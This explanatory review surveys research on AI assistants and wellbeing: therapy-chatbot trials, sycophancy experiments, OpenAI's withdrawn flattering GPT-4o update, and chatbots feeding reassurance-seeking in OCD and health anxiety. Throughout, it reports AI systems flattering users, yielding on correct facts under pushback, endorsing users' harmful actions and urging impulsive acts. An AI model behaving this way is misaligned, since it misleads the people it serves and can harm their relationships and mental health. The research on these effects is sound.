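The statistical evidence is also weaker than the list of benefits suggests. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment does nothing, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if it is below 0.05. When the team tested whether the two groups diverged over time, the significant results for the main scales all had *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.04. Testing more scales makes it more likely that some results will be significant by chance. A strict correction divides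 0.05 by the number of scales. With eight main scales, none of these trends would remain significant, though the sixth-week difference in positive feelings would. However, if the app did nothing, we'd expect the results to be more mixed. I think a small real effect is more likely than none.

Trials in which people used an ordinary assistant are also relevant. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, in which people set a goal and look for small steps towards it. The trial randomly assigned 147 adults to three groups. Two groups were to have nine sessions over three weeks, one with ChatMind and the other with ChatGPT, and the third only filled in questionnaires.

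Scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind (*d* = −0.47) and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (*d* = −0.44) than without any chatbot. Both differences are below the threshold of about 3.3 points that researchers usually treat as the smallest difference a patient would notice. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, on a second depression scale or on wellbeing as measured by the WHO-5, a short World Health Organization questionnaire.

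This was a small pilot, so its results are tentative. More than a third of participants dropped out, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for exactly how many. The comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot was exploratory, and the team didn't correct it for the number of tests. Some participants came from another wellbeing app with the same parent company as ChatMind. Still, the study is some evidence that repeated conversations with a general-purpose assistant can ease low mood for a few weeks.

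Reviews that pool many trials find a similar split between symptoms. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* covers chatbots that teach people to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. These chatbots reduced depression (*d* = −0.40) across ten studies with 1,301 participants, but had almost no effect on anxiety (*d* = −0.03) across eight studies with 1,161 participants. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combines 11 trials with 2,220 people and finds a similar average effect on depression (−0.46), but the interval, −1.02 to 0.10, includes no effect. (The reported *p*-value, 0.01, doesn't fit that interval.) The results varied so much that, by the review's estimate, the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a very large improvement (−1.50) to a considerable worsening (0.58).

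Most older reviews looked at chatbots that follow a script or pick from stored replies, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*. This is another reason these reviews are a poor guide to assistants like ChatGPT.

Studies without a comparison group deserve less weight. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) tracked users of Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, over their first four weeks, with no comparison group. At least two authors list an affiliation with Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. People tend to download such an app when they feel worse than usual, and many would feel better a month later without it.

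### Why do the results differ?

The trials differ in several respects at once, so no single comparison between them can isolate the cause.

| Intervention | Amount of use | Compared with | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice from GPT-4o | one 20-minute conversation | a hobby conversation with GPT-4o | none in overall wellbeing |
| Flourish | six weeks, about 5–20 minutes a week | waiting for access | more positive feelings; no effect on depression or anxiety |
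| ChatGPT for personal problems | nine sessions of at least 10 minutes over three weeks | questionnaires only | lower PHQ-9 depression score; no effect on WHO-5 wellbeing |

The most obvious explanation for the differing results is the comparison group. Chatbots did better than receiving nothing, but a conversation about problems did no better than a conversation about hobbies. Kuta and colleagues found both patterns in a single trial, where each chatbot did better than the questionnaires on one scale and neither did better than the other chatbot. People who receive something new, and know that others are waiting for it, may feel better because of the attention or because they expect to. Cachia and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. If any pleasant conversation with an assistant improves wellbeing, users still benefit, but the benefit would have little to do with the quality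 of the advice.

Repetition may also matter. Six weeks of Flourish at that rate comes to between half an hour and two hours, so the total time people spent differs less than it seems. But the students came back to it on about three and a half days a week, so a suggestion they ignored on Monday could return on Thursday, while participants in the UK trial had one conversation and no prompt to try again. The students' advantage in positive feelings appeared only from the fourth week.

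Flourish, a chatbot app, suggests an activity and then asks how the person feels the next time they open it. Cachia and colleagues suspect that users' gains in belonging came from what they did outside the app, such as expressing gratitude to other people, but they did not test the activities separately from the chatbot.

The evidence on whether structure helps is mixed. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, ChatMind's structured sessions did about as well as open-ended ChatGPT conversations, but the uncertainty range for the difference on the PHQ-9 was *d* = −0.46 to 0.39, so the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile advantage for either. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) describes a pilot in which 45 university students practised mindfulness with a purpose-built AI coach, a general-purpose chatbot or a static web page. Students kept to the programme in 71% of the weeks with the coach, 53% with the web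 page and 42% with the general chatbot. The three groups differed less clearly on questionnaires about mindfulness and handling emotions. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, by contrast, more people completed every session with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%). ChatMind users needed a promotional code to get in, and that inconvenience may explain some of the difference.

Finally, people who start out with more symptoms have more room to improve. Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 patients with conditions such as depression and anxiety for a month-long trial of a generative therapy chatbot, which is covered in the review *The Digital Mirror*. The UK trial recruited from the general public, and people who sleep well and are fairly content can't gain much from a conversation about their career. Cachia and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why Flourish had no effect on depression or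 anxiety. But when they checked whether students who began the trial in poorer mental health gained more from the app, they found no reliable difference.

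## What happens to people whose assistant keeps agreeing with them?

Suppose the freelancer's client learns of the delay and sends an angry email. The freelancer tells an assistant that the client is overreacting and asks what to write back. The assistant has only her side of the story, and the easiest way to please her is to agree. Most of the trials described so far compared a conversation about a problem with a chat about hobbies or with no chatbot at all. In a newer group of experiments, nearly all participants discuss a personal problem, and the researchers vary whether the assistant takes the participant's side.

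Taking someone's side is sycophancy only when it goes further than the case warrants. It comes in several forms:

- Yielding on facts. The assistant correctly tells the freelancer that her contract doesn't allow an extension. She insists that it does, and the assistant apologises and agrees.
- Endorsing an action. It tells her she was right not to warn the client.
- Accepting a framing. She asks how to handle a client who doesn't respect creative work, and it suggests five tactics without mentioning the missed deadline.
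- Flattery. It calls her draft reply masterful.

Yielding on facts is the easiest form of sycophancy to measure, because researchers can use questions with known answers. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a paper on relationship advice, cites a finding that a follow-up as mild as "Are you sure?" can make models change their answer 46% of the time. Endorsement is harder to measure because somebody has to decide what the user should have been told. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that a reply can contradict the user and still be sycophantic. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" disagrees with the statement but approves of the person.

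A model can show one form of sycophancy strongly and another weakly. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) wrote two sets of instructions that made OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini mildly or strongly sycophantic. Both versions affirmed the user in about 94% of replies to social questions. But when the researchers kept arguing for wrong answers to factual questions, the mild version ended up with the right answer 45% of the time and the strong version only 9%.

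### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how training on approval went wrong in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, went along with their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

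The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the sycophantic update. The update did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval had also helped to shape the model, so using it again to help decide on the release was unlikely to reveal a fault it had helped to cause.

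Training on approval may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an early study that found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, and a later check of OpenAI's models of this kind that did not. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which further tuning after that stage made sycophancy worse.

### One conversation about a quarrel

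Cheng and colleagues first measured how often assistants endorse what users do. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The team chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

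The main result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure appears to be the average difference in percentage points across the three sets (48, 51 and 47). On that reading, the models endorsed the user's action in about 87% of the advice requests, compared with 39% for people. They sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts, though the readers never had. In one post, the writer had hung rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The Decoder reports that the top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

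These rates leave out every reply that neither clearly approves nor clearly disapproves. For a typical model, only about 885 of the 3,027 answers to advice requests counted. A model that usually stayed neutral but approved whenever it took a side would therefore score high. The Reddit posts also can't show whether models make the opposite mistake of blaming people who did nothing wrong.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such Reddit posts. They read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the readers who condemned it. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an assistant that either took their side or disapproved. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they had been and how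 willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising.

| Experiment | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect of approval on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel (804 people) | +2.07 points | −1.34 points |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.55 points | −1.04 points |
| Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 points | −0.49 points |

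These differences are large for one short exchange, although they are smaller when people discuss their own lives. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but people who write an apology for an experiment might not send it.

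The experiments compared an approving assistant with a critical one, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the approval. Perhaps the approving assistant left people roughly where they had started and the critical one made them contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had really been at fault, so the critical assistant may have been talking some participants into apologies they didn't owe.

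Participants rated the approving replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving assistant more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers to this intention to return. One conversation can't show dependence in the stronger sense, where a person finds it hard to cut back.

A warm, chatty style made no detectable difference to how people judged the quarrel, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI, though they trusted it less when told. People who saw their adviser as objective were swayed more, and participants often described an assistant that had only echoed their views as "objective" or "fair". If the freelancer asks an assistant because she wants a neutral opinion, she may be especially easy to influence.

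In July 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, printed a letter about it by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that the experiments established cause and effect but questioned the human baseline. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes his argument that people are often sycophantic too, and that highly rated online comments may not resemble what people say to each other in real life. A friend of the freelancer's, for example, would probably be kinder to her than a stranger on Reddit.

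Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an assistant to play, and that people often expect several roles at once. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the quarrel as their baseline, and got similar results with paid online raters instead of Reddit readers. They left open whether friends would have agreed with the user more or less often, so the comparison doesn't show that people hear more agreement from an assistant than they would from a friend.

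### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a neutral condition, which the earlier experiments lacked. The team, which includes Cheng and Lee, ran five studies with 3,075 people in all. They compared a version of GPT-4o that supported the user's views with one that offered several perspectives and took no side. Because GPT-4o tends to affirm people even when it isn't told to, they had it revise each neutral reply to remove any affirming language.

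In the first study, people said they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, participants felt they got more of both from the sycophantic AI than from the neutral one (*d* = 0.54 and 0.73). They did not feel they got more practical advice or more new perspectives from it.

In the third study, 592 people described a personal situation, named someone they would normally talk to about it and then discussed it with one of the two versions. Those who got the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the situation enough (*d* = 0.26). The second result could be good or bad. The freelancer may have talked enough because she now knows what to do, or she may skip a conversation with a friend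 who would have asked why she hadn't warned the client.

The fourth study lasted three weeks. Its 1,364 participants broadly matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI at all. People with an assistant had twelve conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan might be unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm.

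People with the sycophantic assistant reported lower satisfaction with their social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20), though they spent no less time with others. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to their assistant as to friends and family. People with the neutral assistant preferred friends and family more strongly, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19).

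Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on how well people felt others understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions, or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. People who used the sycophantic version were in no better or worse a mood than those in the other two AI groups. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's point of view less, than one with the neutral version did. This fits the suspicion that part of the large effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving replies, though the two teams asked different questions.

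The trial is evidence of a small difference between two kinds of assistant, but it doesn't show that people with an agreeable assistant ended up worse off than people without one. Its main results compare the AI groups only with one another. The researchers tracked advice-seeking and social satisfaction during the three weeks, but the group with no AI filled in only the first and last surveys. The results therefore don't show whether the sycophantic assistant made people's social lives less satisfying or the neutral one made them more satisfying.

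The result on social satisfaction also came from an exploratory measure, though the team had listed that measure in advance. An effect of this size could still matter if it reached hundreds of millions of people, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, or if it grew over months. It could equally level off or fade as users got tired of the agreement. Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations (Stanford, 2026), but a three-week study is too short to show whether they do.

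People with the sycophantic assistant also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which a content analysis found was more self-focused and less considerate of others. People often don't act on their intentions, but when they do, the assistant's agreement could affect people other than the user.

### What users notice and what they want

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

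Naveed and Fain found a similar preference when they randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, two were sycophantic, and one was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the strongly sycophantic one, and rated it lower for respect (3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47). But neither sycophantic version did better than the ordinary model, so beyond a certain point, extra agreement apparently doesn't benefit the developer.

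The same experiment's results are somewhat reassuring. People changed their opinion in about 37% of the discussions, with no detectable difference between versions of the assistant. They became less confident in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4% with the ordinary model. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two complaint emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them using an assistant's feedback. The emails improved slightly with every version of the assistant, and those revised with the accuracy-first version were no better than the rest. However, the tasks were easy, and a language model graded the emails. An assistant's praise would probably matter more if the draft had a serious flaw.

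Many users recognise sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People complained about replies that opened by praising the question and closed by offering to do more. Some tested ChatGPT by deliberately proposing a bad business idea, pretending to be somebody else, or putting the same question to another assistant. Others noticed that it reversed its position when they reworded the question.

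Serious concern, such as the fear that ChatGPT was encouraging people to cut off their friends, appeared in roughly 9% of the discussions. The researchers estimated this share by counting words, and they found the posts by searching for terms related to flattery, so the figure is weak evidence about users in general. People who never notice the flattery, for example, have no reason to post about it.

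Other users valued the affirmation, especially people who were isolated or coping with trauma or mental illness. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't try to remove it entirely. The Reddit posts they studied show that people want affirmation and feel helped by it, but can't establish that it improves their health.

Affirmation is also sometimes correct. If the freelancer asks whether she was selfish to charge a client for extra work the client had ordered, an honest assistant should tell her that she wasn't. A person who habitually blames herself may need to hear that often, and a count of approving replies would make a good assistant look sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that developers should keep assistants supportive but have them respond differently when a conversation starts to drift towards agreement that the facts don't justify.

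### Do newer models agree less?

Anthropic had a language model look for signs of sycophancy, such as praise out of proportion to an idea's merit, in the sample of real personal guidance conversations from March and April 2026 described earlier. It found them in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Across all topics, the rate was 18% when users pushed back against what Claude had said. By these figures, a typical Claude user gets much less sycophancy than the sycophantic group in the three-week trial, whose assistant had instructions to agree in every session.

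To train its next models, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which a user pushes back, for example by adding a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. To test the result, the researchers had the new models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other subjects.

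The test was deliberately hard, since a model tends to stay consistent with what it has apparently already said. But Claude models did the grading, and the conversations came from users who had chosen to send feedback. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many things change between models.

Naveed and Fain's measurements, made independently of any developer, are less encouraging. They asked GPT-5.4-mini questions with two possible answers after telling it which one the user believed. Without special instructions, it chose the user's answer 72 to 80% of the time, where an impartial model would average about 50%. When they repeatedly challenged it on factual questions, its final answer was right 60% of the time.

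On one measure, GPT-5.4-mini does look better than earlier models. The researchers described each moral conflict from both sides and checked whether the model told both people they were in the right. It did so in 25% of cases. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports 48% for 11 earlier models on what seems to be the same test. This is only a hint that the rate has fallen, because GPT-5.4-mini is a single, fairly small model.

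### Attempts at a remedy

Users can try telling the assistant not to flatter them. *SWAY* (2026) reports that the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" reduced sycophancy in some models, barely changed it in others and made it worse in a few. Fuller instructions seem to work better. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version had to judge each claim on its merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. It kept the right answer under pressure 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model. But people liked this version least, so a developer that relied on ratings might well reject it.

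Rewording the message may be easier. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes experiments in which models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, especially when users sounded certain or wrote from their own point of view. Turning the statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did. Instead of writing "I'm sure my client is overreacting", the freelancer could ask whether a client in this position has good reason to be angry.

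Lawmakers in California and New York have considered requiring warnings on some chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In the study, 2,610 people each talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and some saw a banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and for one group the banner added that this can harm relationships and wellbeing.

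Both fuller warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and feel less inclined to use it again (*d* between −0.11 and −0.18). Neither detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The title's claim that labels don't change the chatbot's influence is a little too strong. The team decided before the experiment to treat a label as ineffective only if the results ruled out a benefit of 0.15 or more. For the sense of being right, the uncertainty ranges for the two warnings extended to benefits of 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible.

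A simulation had suggested that warnings could be more effective. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), simulated users who suspected that their chatbot was sycophantic became convinced of false beliefs much less often than those who did not. But the simulated users were ideal reasoners, who gave each reply exactly as much less weight as their suspicion justified. In the labelling experiment, people became more suspicious but did not give the advice detectably less weight.

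Letting users choose an assistant's style is unlikely to help much, because most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants picked the sycophantic version. The remaining option is to change the models themselves. After the withdrawal in 2025, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model that behaved badly, even if users liked it. The researchers who ran the labelling experiment suggest that assistants could present several perspectives, or ask questions that help people think before taking a side.

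The three-week trial, which included a neutral assistant that offered several perspectives, comes closest to testing such a change over time. People who used the neutral assistant were 0.19 points more satisfied with their social interactions than those who used the sycophantic one, and mood was about the same in both groups.

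## Can an assistant help people avoid what they need to face?

An assistant can keep people stuck without flattering them. Suppose the freelancer has told her client about the delay and hasn't had a reply after three hours. She asks an assistant whether her message sounded rude. It replies that the message is polite and that clients often take a day to answer. The reply is accurate, but she asks again that evening.

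The loop runs like this:

1. A doubt or a task makes her anxious.
2. She asks the assistant about it.
3. The reply is calm and plausible.
4. Her anxiety drops within seconds.
5. Because asking brought relief, she asks sooner the next time she is anxious.

This is negative reinforcement, and an accurate reply may reinforce asking more strongly than a wrong one, because it is easier to believe. The freelancer wants to be certain that she hasn't offended the client, and no honest answer can give her that. "Clients often take a day" doesn't rule out that this client is furious, so the doubt comes back in a slightly different form. She also never finds out whether her worry would have faded by itself. When the client sends a friendly reply the next morning, she may feel that checking got her through the night.

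Asking once is ordinary. Plenty of people have a colleague look over an awkward email and then forget about it.

### What exposure therapy does instead

Clinicians know this loop best from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and feel driven to do things that relieve the distress (compulsions). Reassurance seeking, or repeatedly asking for confirmation that all is well, is a common compulsion. It is also a safety behaviour, something a person does to prevent a feared outcome or feel protected from it. People with panic disorder or severe health anxiety have safety behaviours too, such as repeatedly taking their pulse.

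The best-supported psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which the patient deliberately faces what they fear and resists the compulsion. For example, a patient terrified of giving offence might send a message without rereading it, and then not ask anyone how it sounded.

Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain why withholding reassurance matters. According to the current theory, exposure builds a new memory of safety that competes with the old fear rather than erasing it. Patients learn most when what happens differs from what they predicted, and they have to stay uncertain long enough to find out. Reassurance ends the uncertainty early, so they never learn whether the prediction was wrong.

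Other people usually limit reassurance without meaning to, because relatives get tired and friends lose patience. In their letter *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD*, the psychiatrists Friars and Flynn (2025) point out that a chatbot gives none of the social cues that signal "enough is enough". Zaboski and colleagues list what makes reassurance hard to resist: it comes quickly, settles the doubt, fits the particular fear, is easy to get and never runs out. They say that a person who always answered instantly and with complete certainty would cause the same trouble, and that an assistant that hedges should cause less.

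The argument that reassurance from an AI could be harmful is based on an analogy with families. When relatives regularly answer a patient's compulsive requests for reassurance, symptoms tend to get worse and treatment tends to work less well, though families probably also give in more often to people who are more ill. Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI weakens what people learn in exposure therapy.

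### Asking for reassurance again and again

The most detailed record of this kind of use comes from one person. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) reconstructs 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms that its first author had over three years, using his chat logs and other dated records. He turned to ChatGPT in 31 of them. During one, he sent it a blood-pressure reading and asked whether he was safe. ChatGPT reassured him, he measured again, and in its next reply ChatGPT began to ask why. When he reported that the reading had "finally" come down to 125/79, ChatGPT told him to stop checking. He then admitted to more than 30 measurements in half an hour. The excerpt ends with ChatGPT's advice to stop, so it doesn't show whether he did.

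He could sort 636 of ChatGPT's replies by their main purpose. Of these, 114 mainly reassured him, which encouraged more checking, and almost as many, 97, were mainly meant to interrupt his checking. Some of the 207 replies that mainly explained a symptom may also have reassured him.

His full panic attacks became much less frequent over the three years, but he still sometimes went back to repeated checking. He was also seeing a counsellor every month and taking medication for most of that time, so we can't tell from the record what ChatGPT contributed. He coded all the material himself, so this is only a careful case report.

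*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) covers 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD. In 31 of them, people described using AI for compulsions by asking it for reassurance, confessing to it or having it make decisions for them. One poster said ChatGPT had refused to keep answering reassurance questions, and another said it had encouraged a compulsion. Some had switched to AI to spare their families. One suspected that friends saw an improvement only because the questions now went to ChatGPT.

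Barkhuff found the posts by keyword and was the only person to code them, so the counts don't show how common such use is. Most of the other evidence is weaker. Futurism's *ChatGPT Is Sending People Into Obsessive Spirals of Hypochrondria* retells a report in *The Atlantic* about a man in Liverpool who spent over 100 hours talking to ChatGPT after a blood test suggested he might have cancer. Follow-up tests showed that he didn't, but he kept returning to the chatbot. Four therapists told *The Atlantic* that more of their clients were using chatbots to manage health anxiety, but therapists seldom meet people who asked once, felt better and stopped.

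A survey in Poland, *Generative AI use before medical visits*, seems to be evidence against the loop but doesn't rule it out. The more people trusted AI, the less they tended to report that it had made them more anxious (a correlation of −0.54). The AI may have reassured them, or those it frightened may have stopped trusting it. Even if it did reassure them, that is consistent with the loop, in which people also feel better at first.

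Older research suggests that the effect of checking symptoms online depends on the person. According to *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), one study found that people with high health anxiety felt more anxious afterward, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* states that there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria, meaning health searches that end in distress.

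Zaboski and colleagues suggest that therapists treat the assistant like any other source of reassurance. A patient might begin by allowing themselves one question, with no follow-ups or rewording, and later make small decisions before consulting the AI, then without consulting it. *Your chatbot isn't a therapist*, written by clinicians for The Straits Times, describes having patients paste in instructions that tell the chatbot to withhold reassurance on certain topics, and says this works as a "speed bump". However, anyone desperate enough can open a new chat without the instructions, and Zaboski and colleagues warn that testing whether the block still works can itself become a compulsion. Nobody has yet tested their programme as a whole.

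### Planning and redrafting in place of acting

In the days before the freelancer told her client, she asked the assistant for a recovery plan, then a comparison of two ways to organise the remaining work, then advice on how clients react to delays, then a gentler draft. Each request was sensible, but by Friday she had learned a good deal about late projects and still hadn't told the client that this one was late.

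*GenAI Use and GenAI-Assisted Learning Procrastination in University Students* defines procrastination as deliberately delaying the start or completion of something one ought or intends to do. According to one influential account in psychology, people procrastinate to repair their mood in the short term. The task makes them feel bad and putting it off makes them feel better, but they suffer for it later. Redrafting feels like work, so the freelancer may not feel the guilt that could otherwise push her to act.

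Her fourth request could be worth making, unlike a fourth request for reassurance, because some plans do need revising. Her transcript would look much the same whether she was preparing or stalling, at least until she sent the message or failed to.

No published trial appears to have measured whether using a general-purpose assistant leads people to avoid more of what they dread. The nearest trials test remedies for procrastination. For example, *Development of a Mobile Intervention for Procrastination Augmented With a Semigenerative Chatbot* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared a to-do app for university students with and without a built-in chatbot. Trials like this can't show whether everyday use of ChatGPT makes people procrastinate, because they test chatbots built to reduce procrastination.

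There is better evidence that assistants help people start tasks, at least ones they don't dread. In a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 77 novices did laboratory tasks with access to language models and 76 did them with only the internet. More of the group with language models began the tasks, and that group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. It also succeeded at the cell-culture task about six days sooner. An assistant can evidently help when people don't know how to begin, but this may not apply to the freelancer, who already knows how to send an email.

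Other tools try to get people working again after they have stalled. *Walk in Their Shoes to Navigate Your Own Path* (2025) describes CatAlyst, a browser extension that generates text for an unfinished piece of writing to draw the writer back to it. It also mentions research on language models that break academic work into personalised steps with deadlines. A stalled writer is more like the freelancer than a laboratory novice is, because the writer's obstacle may be reluctance.

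The UK trial of personal advice is also mildly reassuring. Three-quarters of the people who discussed a problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice, so for most of them, talking about the problem didn't seem to replace acting on it. But they may have followed only the easy parts.

### Handing over hard conversations

One poster in Barkhuff's sample gets anxious about writing to a supervisor and has ChatGPT phrase the emails. Barkhuff treats this as handing over decisions, one of the compulsions she expects to make OCD worse. Zaboski and colleagues, by contrast, list drafting emails among the useful things AI does for patients. They warn that a treatment that leaves someone unable to draft an email has only replaced one impairment with another.

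Both could be right about different people, and one sentence from a Reddit post isn't enough to tell which is right about the poster. If the poster now sends the supervisor emails they would never have sent alone, they are facing more than before. If they used to write those emails with some discomfort and now can't write one without ChatGPT, they are still afraid and no longer get the practice.

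People who fear a conversation have the most reason to have it with a chatbot instead. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* found that the main motives of people who use the mental health chatbot Clare included avoiding face-to-face contact and managing nervousness and embarrassment. The International OCD Foundation's *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* (2026) cites a study suggesting that people seek reassurance from each other when they want emotional support, and from the internet when they feel ashamed or fear judgement.

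The implications of this are disputed. The psychologist Javad Abbasi Jondani argues in a theoretical paper that easy comfort from a chatbot leads people to put off therapy and withdraw from others. But much of the evidence so far consists of case reports and early surveys, as Dolan (2026) notes in *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms*. Shame also keeps some people from telling anyone about a problem, and for them a chatbot might be a first step towards telling a person. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chat leaves people feeling they have talked about a problem enough, which gives some reason to worry that they may not take that step.

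### Rehearsal and guided exposure

An assistant can also help people face what they fear. In imaginal exposure, someone pictures a feared situation vividly and repeatedly, often by listening to a recorded script. Many people find the scripts hard to write. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety*, built a chatbot that writes them. The user picks one of eight situations, such as a party, a job interview or a confrontation. The chatbot asks about the place, the sounds, the other people and the user's feelings, then turns the answers into a present-tense script and an audio recording.

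Nineteen young adults with mild to moderate symptoms did 88 of these exercises over two weeks. One said it had helped with an interview, and another said it had stopped them from imagining the worst about meeting a new roommate. A third felt that it "just regurgitated" what they had typed. The study excluded people with severe symptoms. It also had no comparison group and relied on a survey at the end, so it tests whether people like the tool but doesn't show whether anyone went to a party they would otherwise have skipped. *VChatter* (2025), which has chatbots play the other people in feared situations, involved only ten users.

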